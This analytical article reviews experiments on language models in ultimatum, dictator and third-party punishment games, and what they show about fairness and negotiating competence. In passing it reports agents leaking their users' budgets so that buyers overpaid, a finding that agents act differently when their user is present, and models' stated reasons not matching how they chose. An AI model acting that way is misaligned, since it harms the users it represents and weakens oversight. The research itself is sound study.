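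In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for human customers in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money over time, and employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 but also rewrote the instructions, so any change in the shop's profits may not be due to the newer models alone.

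### Which results carry over from the game

The markets differ from the ultimatum game in several ways that affect what a model can earn.

| Feature | Ultimatum game | Anthropic's employee market | Bargaining over retail products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private values | None, since both players know the sum | Each agent knows its own user's prices | Cost and budget are private |
| Outside option | Nothing | Trade with someone else, or don't trade | Don't trade |
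| Competition | None | Many buyers and sellers | None |
| Repeated contact | None in the one-shot game | Counteroffers, among colleagues | Counteroffers, up to 30 rounds |
| Human principal | Usually none | 69 real people | Simulated by the prompt |

Outside options and competition should protect a weak agent. In the bike example, the seller would accept $30 and the buyer would pay $80. With no other buyer, any price in between is possible, and a weak seller might settle for $35. If a second buyer offers $60, the seller has no reason to take less, so the lowest price it should get rises from $30 to $60. GPT-4.1 mini had no such alternative when it was left with about $17 of $100 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that split is a poor forecast of market prices.

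An agent benefits only if it looks for the second buyer and waits for the offer, which may be part of what Opus did better with the ruby. Competition can also hurt an agent that bargains too hard. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) studies markets such as freight brokering, where a matching system can replace an agreed deal with a better one. An agent that gets good prices in such a market may still end up with no partner.

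The advantage of making the last offer is even less likely to carry over to real trades, because it depends on a deadline that both sides know, after which they lose everything. In an ordinary market, a seller whose negotiation fails still has the item and can try again.

An ultimatum game responder who accepts $1 of $100 gains a dollar, but in a market where traders have private values, a seller who accepts any positive price may sell far below cost. A market agent needs to respect its user's limit, and acceptance thresholds from the ultimatum game don't show whether it will. Agents can also leak their users' private values. In the retail negotiations, many buyers revealed their budget early on when the seller asked. Sellers then aimed for that number, and some buyers paid more than the retail price as a result.

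Offers in the game are especially hard to generalize to real trading because a trading agent acts for a person. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated offer to another AI fell from 92% to 20% when it advised a person instead of playing for itself. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that even the user's presence changes how an agent negotiates. Users also want different things, so an agent that accepts a low price may be doing its job well. One Anthropic employee told his agent that he would rather seem nice than haggle, because he would be trading with coworkers.

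Repeated contact could also make concessions worthwhile, as when GPT-4 proposers raised their offers after a rejection. But this benefit depends on the other side remembering earlier deals, and agents that start each deal afresh would not.

Two findings from the simulated games seem to carry over. Stronger models tended to get better terms from weaker ones in both markets, and opening prices influenced the result, as they did in Cosentino and colleagues' simulated car sales.

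The size of the gap is harder to compare, because market studies usually measure prices and the ultimatum game measures shares. If Anthropic's seller and buyer effects simply add up, an item sold for $5.13 more when Opus sold to Haiku than when Haiku sold to Opus. Let G be the total gain from the trade, meaning the most the buyer would pay minus the least the seller would accept. Averaged over the two roles, the stronger model's share of the gain is

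share = 1/2 + 5.13 / (2G)

Opus gets 63% of the gain if G is $20 and 82% if G is $8, even though the two prices differ by $5.13 in both cases. The 82% split is about as unequal as Gemini's split with GPT-4.1 mini.

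## What offers, rejections and payoffs show about fairness

In Anthropic's employee market, Opus users got better prices than Haiku users, yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Both results can be right, because participants rated single deals, while the price gap describes how users fared overall. Researchers often call a model fair based on only one kind of evidence, such as its making an equal offer or rejecting a low one, but caution, memory or politeness could produce the same behavior.

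### Four kinds of fairness

The word covers at least four things that researchers can measure separately:

- Equal division: the model splits the money evenly.
- Costly punishment: the model gives up money so that someone who divides unequally gets less.
- Equal treatment: the model makes the same decision for partners who differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as their names.
- Equal results: users do equally well whichever model represents them.

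GPT-4o divides equally but doesn't punish. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it gave away exactly half in the dictator game and accepted $1 out of $100 as a responder. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite combination in two other experiments. It gave nothing in Polachek and colleagues' dictator game, where the prompt recommended low gifts, but in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) it readily paid to punish a player who had kept 16 of 30 points.

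A model can also punish low offers without treating partners equally. The largest model tested by Aher and colleagues correctly predicted that people would reject very low offers, but it also predicted that men would accept a low offer from a woman far more often than women would accept one from a man. By contrast, GPT-5 mini as a responder sets almost the same minimum acceptable offer for people and AI models. That minimum is below 1%, so it rejects almost no offers.

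It isn't always obvious which partners count as alike. Araujo and Uhlig estimate by regression that when DeepSeek R1 32B plays for itself with $10,000, it offers 50% to a person and 6% to another AI. The lower offer may be reasonable if the other AI has no use for money, but not if it represents a person.

Whether users get equal results depends on the whole market, so an agent can behave fairly in each deal and still leave its user worse off. Two Opus agents settled on a halfway price for the folding bike, which looks like an even compromise, but Haiku got much less when it sold the same bike to the same buyer. Even if all agents met in the middle, users whose agents made weaker opening offers would still get worse deals.

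People may also hold AI agents to a stricter standard than they hold each other. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, 1,153 British adults rated eleven ways of dividing £10 in the dictator game and could earn a bonus for matching the most common answer. They judged splits less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf, although the most common response didn't change. In a second experiment, people considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a person.

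### Four explanations for an equal offer

A model that offers half in the ultimatum game may have a preference for equality, in the sense that its choices consistently favor equal outcomes. It may also be reducing the risk of rejection, or repeating a result from the many published experiments in which people offer 40% to 50%. Or it may have an assistant's habit of pleasing whoever it deals with, which developers can reinforce by training on human ratings.

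These explanations predict different behavior in four tests.

| Explanation | Dictator game | Responding to an unequal split drawn by a computer | Same payoffs in an unfamiliar story | Advising a proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for equality | Gives half | Rejects it as often as one a player chose | Still offers half | Recommends half |
| Hedge against rejection | Gives nothing | Accepts it | Offers the same if the risk is the same | Recommends the same offer |
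| Remembered result | Gives what dictators usually give | Answers as people in experiments do | Offer may change completely | Recommends the usual offer |
| Habit of pleasing | Still gives | Accepts it | Gives less if nobody is there to please | Recommends keeping more |

The dictator game is the best test for hedging, the unfamiliar story for memory, and the change from player to adviser for pleasing. None is perfect. In the adviser test, for example, a model that favors equal splits when it plays for itself might not recommend them when the money belongs to a user, and one that tends to please everyone might still recommend half.

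The computer draw separates a dislike of unequal outcomes from a wish to punish whoever chose them. People seem to have both. *Ultimatum game* (2023) discusses an experiment in which responders rejected the same unfair offer more often when the proposer could have offered an equal split than when the only alternative favored the responder by as much as the offer favored the proposer. Because the offer was the same in both cases, a preference about outcomes can't explain the difference. The experimenters attributed it to the proposer's intentions, while *Ultimatum game* argues that regret could also explain it.

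There is little evidence on how language models would respond to a split drawn by a computer. Bin Tareaf came close by fixing in advance the offers that responders received, but a proper test would also tell half of the models that a computer had drawn the split and the other half that a player had chosen it. That test would still cover only responders, and GPT-4o's answers suggest that a model's behavior in one role does not reliably predict its behavior in the other.

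### What the tests have found

Hedging can't be the whole explanation, since many models also give close to half in the dictator game. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested how ten open-weight models from five developers responded to an unfamiliar story and to a change of role. In their version of the dictator game, the dictator keeps everything if the recipient refuses the gift, so a dictator who wants money should give nothing.

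Cook and colleagues used three versions of the prompt, in which the model advised "Player A", played as Player A in a game described in the third person, or played directly against the person writing the prompt. The table gives their regression estimates for five of the models.

| Model | Gift when advising | Gift when playing as Player A | Gift when playing the prompt's writer |
|---|---|---|---|
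| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

The first three models advise a dictator to keep nearly everything but give much more when they play that role themselves. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game. An assistant that serves its user would behave this way, but so would a model that sets its own preference aside when giving advice. Microsoft's Phi 4 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 recommend giving about half, even to someone who could keep everything without risk. Neither hedging nor serving the user explains that advice. The remaining explanations are a general preference for equality, a remembered result or a wish to please everyone.

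The small Mistral models give far less to the person writing the prompt than to an unnamed Player B. This is evidence against the idea that they give money away to please people, because they should then give that person the most.

For the unfamiliar story, Cook and colleagues turned the game into a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000, and if the buyer refuses, the trader still gets the full market value. The payoffs match the dictator game, so the trader earns the most by offering no discount. The models' answers moved towards zero under this description, and both Llama 4 models chose exactly zero. Judging by the models' written reasoning, the new story seems to have worked partly because it led them to rely less on the academic literature on such games.

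That supports the memory explanation, but the new story changed more than the familiar wording. A person who would share unearned money with a stranger has no reason to give a bank a discount, and people also share less with someone who seems socially distant. A better-controlled story would still have two people split money they hadn't earned, such as two flatmates who receive an unexpected refund, and would remove only the phrases that identify the experiment.

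Changing the payoffs in a familiar game avoids this problem. When Bin Tareaf changed them in the ultimatum game, only one of twelve models responded correctly. In his original design, models received offers from copies of themselves. Seven of nine never faced an offer between 30 and 40 points, the range where memory and calculation lead to different answers, so he added fixed offers.

His prisoner's dilemma gives a clearer example of memory. He changed the payoffs so that cooperating was more profitable whatever the other player did. Qwen 3 32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of the final rounds. People often defect at the end of the normal game, where it pays, but in the altered game defecting only loses money. A preference for equality or for money wouldn't produce this pattern.

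Memorisation can make a model look selfish as well as generous, because the published literature contains both the selfish solution and the equal splits that people offer. GPT-4 tended to accept any positive amount, but stopped doing so consistently when Bianchi and colleagues added a turn, so it may have memorised the selfish solution. Testing for memorisation requires changing the game, because almost any answer to the standard version appears somewhere in the literature.

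### What models give as their reasons

Araujo and Uhlig asked every model to explain its offer and sorted the explanations into three groups. In the first, models used backward induction and recommended the minimum offer. In the second, they appealed to equality, as when DeepSeek proposed an equal split so that both sides would have an incentive to accept. In the third, they supported very generous offers, mainly to avoid rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and give the other $9 to an AI, because this would make acceptance likely without leaving the person "completely destitute".

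In the explanations for generous offers, fairness appears mostly as a way to get the offer accepted. Taken at face value, this favors hedging against rejection over a preference for equality as the reason for those offers. It would also explain why a model could talk about fairness and still offer different shares to different partners.

The explanations are weak evidence, however. The prompts already state that both players get nothing if the responder declines, and then ask how much to propose "and why", so a model that mentions the risk of rejection may only be repeating the question. Araujo and Uhlig also found that many models kept using the language of fairness when the stakes or the opponent changed and the models no longer offered equal splits. A reason given for both a 50% offer and a 10% offer can't explain the difference between them.

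Cook and colleagues' dictator game is a stronger check because the dictator gains if the recipient refuses. Phi 4 and Gemma 3 nevertheless gave reasons that belong to the ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified giving 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3 gave nothing and wrote that it was betting the recipient would accept "something rather than nothing".

A model's stated reasons can also change while its offer stays the same. When Cook and colleagues had Mistral Small 3.1 answer as an accountant called Kathleen, it offered 45%, which it attributed to her professional values and to giving both sides an incentive to accept. Across 60 personas, the choice of persona explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in each of the other six models tested.

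Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reasons do not reliably show how it reached its offer. Yet they conclude that these reasons confirm that the generous offers are "features" of the models rather than errors, which the reasons alone cannot establish. They also use the reasons to dismiss the possibility that models copy published results, but a model can copy a result without mentioning its source.

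One of the errors they list may not be an error. Some models call a very generous split a Nash equilibrium, and it can be one, though it doesn't meet the stricter standard of subgame perfection.

Editing a model's explanation would be a better way to test whether it affects the offer than reading it. In Araujo and Uhlig's answer format, the explanation comes before the amounts, so it could influence the offer. Researchers could replace an explanation about rejection with one about equality, let the model complete the answer, and see whether the offer changes. If it doesn't, the explanation probably had little effect on the choice.

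### Punishing other people's unfairness

A responder who rejects a low offer may be defending a norm or resenting a personal loss. Liu and colleagues removed the personal loss by using third-party punishment. One player divides 30 points with another, in one of six ways from 15–15 to 20–10. An observer with 10 points can then spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The observer gains nothing from this, and the other player's share stays the same.

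The researchers gave each combination of split and cost to 1,017 people and to 1,017 simulated by each of four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each simulated person had the age, gender and psychological test scores of a real participant.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The published ratio for DeepSeek-V3, 8.4, must be a misprint, because the regression coefficient beside it corresponds to a ratio in the tens of millions. A ratio that large usually means the model made the same choice almost every time.

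People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rose sharply between 15–15 and 16–14 and then stayed high, and cost generally affected them less than it affected people. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to cost than the other two and behaved more like people.

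Part of the gap arose because Liu and colleagues asked people and models, before each decision, to rate how pleasant and how intense their emotions were. In a follow-up without these ratings, punishment fell, and it fell by more in three of the four models than in people.

The models also had no real money at stake, and the people had very little. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost a person about one US cent. People still punished less as the price rose, which makes the models' weaker response to price more striking, but this result doesn't show what a model would do with a user's money.

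The experiment shows that the ratings change the decision. Liu and colleagues argue that this rules out a pattern merely inherited from the training text, but such a pattern would predict the same effect. Stories and reports often describe angry people who punish wrongdoers, so a model that has just written down a strong negative emotion could continue with punishment because the text it learned from usually does.

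Given these results, a model that accepts every offer may still punish unfairness towards others, so its acceptance doesn't show that it lacks a rule against unequal division.

### Whether models have human-like preferences

The case for human-like preferences rests mainly on averages. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews a 2024 study by Mei and others that compared OpenAI's chatbots with 88,595 people in games including the ultimatum game. On average, the chatbots were "statistically indistinguishable from a random human", though they put more weight on the other player's payoff. A model can pass this test, like Wang and colleagues' version of it, by always giving the same popular answer.

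Failing to find a significant difference between a model and humans doesn't show that they behave similarly. Suppose a model's average offer is 10 percentage points above the human average, with a margin of error of 15 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the true gap could be as large as 25 points. Bin Tareaf tested for similarity by requiring the whole 90% interval for the difference to fall within 5 points of zero. One of twelve models passed for ultimatum offers, and none passed for gifts in the dictator game.

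*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* summarises an experiment by Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen that estimated GPT-4o's preferences directly by having it play ultimatum games, trust games and prisoner's dilemmas. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, its dislike of being behind, a, was 0.18, close to the human figure of 0.16. Its dislike of being ahead, b, was 0.67, almost three times the human 0.24. The threshold formula, a / (1 + 2a), gives 13% for GPT-4o and 12% for people, if one ignores a further parameter for moral rules. But GPT-4o's acceptance of $1 in Wang and colleagues' experiment implies an a close to zero, so the match with people depends on the experiment.

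Cook and colleagues also estimate b, but their data can't really show what they conclude, that most of their models dislike inequality more than people do. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator with b = 0.6 and one with b = 3 both give exactly half. Only the random scatter around one half distinguishes them, so the estimate depends on assumptions about that scatter.

For eight of the nine fitted models, b is between about 1.5 and 3.7. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values that high. A model with b = 1.5 that holds $60 while the other player holds $40 has a satisfaction of 60 − 1.5 × 20 = 30. If it destroyed $10 of its own money, its satisfaction would rise to 50 − 1.5 × 10 = 35. Researchers could easily test the estimate by offering a model this choice, and the estimate would be wrong if the model kept the $10.

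Teo argues against treating models as stand-ins for people. He collects fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 and finds it strikingly consistent that models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to the equilibrium prediction than people. But in the ultimatum game, a fairer offer is further from equilibrium, so a review that counts both as the same kind of divergence would find consistency in almost any results. Teo's table also shows that two of the fifteen studies have no human comparison, and he could rarely extract the size of a difference because he relied largely on abstracts.

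Teo argues that people depart from the textbook solution because their ability to calculate is limited, while models retrieve that solution from their training text. If so, models should offer close to nothing in the ultimatum game. GPT-5 mini does, but other models offer half or more. The prediction also conflicts with Teo's own summary of the bargaining studies, in which models make more equal offers than people.

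His more useful suggestion is to compare patterns instead of averages, such as how behavior changes over repeated play. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none did by the tenth, so a one-shot experiment would have made most of the models look human. People's contributions usually decline over time, but only one model's did. Seven models' contributions rose and three stayed the same.

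### Strategic competence needs the same tests

A high payoff is weak evidence of skill unless the opponent is known. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned $83.35 from GPT-4.1 mini partly because GPT-4.1 mini was willing to accept small shares. A proposer that always demanded 85% might have done about as well.

Low offers are no better as evidence about fairness. DeepSeek-R1 offered 4% under a prompt that recommended low offers, so it may simply have followed the advice. A selfish responder should accept every offer in the normal one-shot game, but Qwen 3 8B accepted every offer even when rejecting paid more.

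An auction experiment by Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, shows that different strategies can produce equally good results. They used a type of sealed auction in which bidders do best to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do. In 30 trials with each of two models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. One model bid its true value every time, while the other bid close to its true value but matched it exactly only once.

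Competence means that a model changes its behavior when the best choice changes. In the invented example from the first section, two proposers with fixed rules would earn these shares of the best payoff:

| Proposer | Against the choosy responder | Against the undemanding responder |
|---|---|---|
| Always offers 40% | 100% | 61% |
| Always offers 10% | 33% | 91% |

A competent proposer would do well against both responders after seeing how often each accepts different offers. Researchers could test the model's competence by giving it the acceptance rates and then changing them. They could run a similar test by changing the number of turns in the multi-round game.

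A model could pass these tests and still choose to share equally when its instructions allow it. Fairness and competence are therefore separate questions, and the same 40% offer can't be used to judge both.

### What a sound fairness claim would report

A claim about a named model should first state which kind of fairness it concerns. It should then report:

- The exact version, the date, the temperature and whether reasoning was on. Product names such as "ChatGPT" cover many different models.
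- The full prompt, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or company sets before the conversation. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that these significantly change how models divide money in the dictator game.
- Whom the model plays for, and whether the partner is a person or an AI.
- Results in both roles, with and without the responder's veto, and in at least one disguised or altered game.
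- The full range of answers as well as the average, which can hide very different offers.
- The share of invalid replies and how the researchers handled them. Only four of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed gave this figure.
- For a claim about equal results, what users gained when different models represented them.

The way a question is presented affects a model's choices as much as its content does. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of listing options, and Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of two options, without changing any words or payoffs, reduced Qwen 3 14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

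Researchers should therefore spend their queries on many wordings instead of repeating one. Let w be the standard deviation between wordings and r the standard deviation between repeated answers to one wording. With m wordings and n repetitions of each, the margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(w² / m + r² / (m × n))

Suppose w is 10 percentage points and r is 5. Asking one wording 150 times gives a margin of about 20 points, and more repetitions would barely reduce it. Asking 15 wordings 10 times each also takes 150 queries, but the margin falls to about 5 points.

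Someone also needs to read a sample of the replies. After Albayaydh and Zhao corrected errors in the program that detected agreements in their negotiations, the gap between the two models' success rates shrank, leaving them at about 97% and 93%.

Bin Tareaf suggests grading claims by how much testing they survive. A finding is exploratory if it holds for at least one model under the standard prompt. It is robust if it also holds when the wording and payoffs change, in at least three model families. It is transferable to people only if it also matches human results closely and seems to arise in the same way. None of his bargaining results rated higher than exploratory. He devised the scale after depositing his analysis plan, and other researchers might set different thresholds.

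By these standards, Wang and colleagues' data support only the narrow claim that, under one prompt, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o divided money equally as a dictator and accepted almost nothing as a responder. Because of the responder result, the data don't show that GPT-4o is fair.
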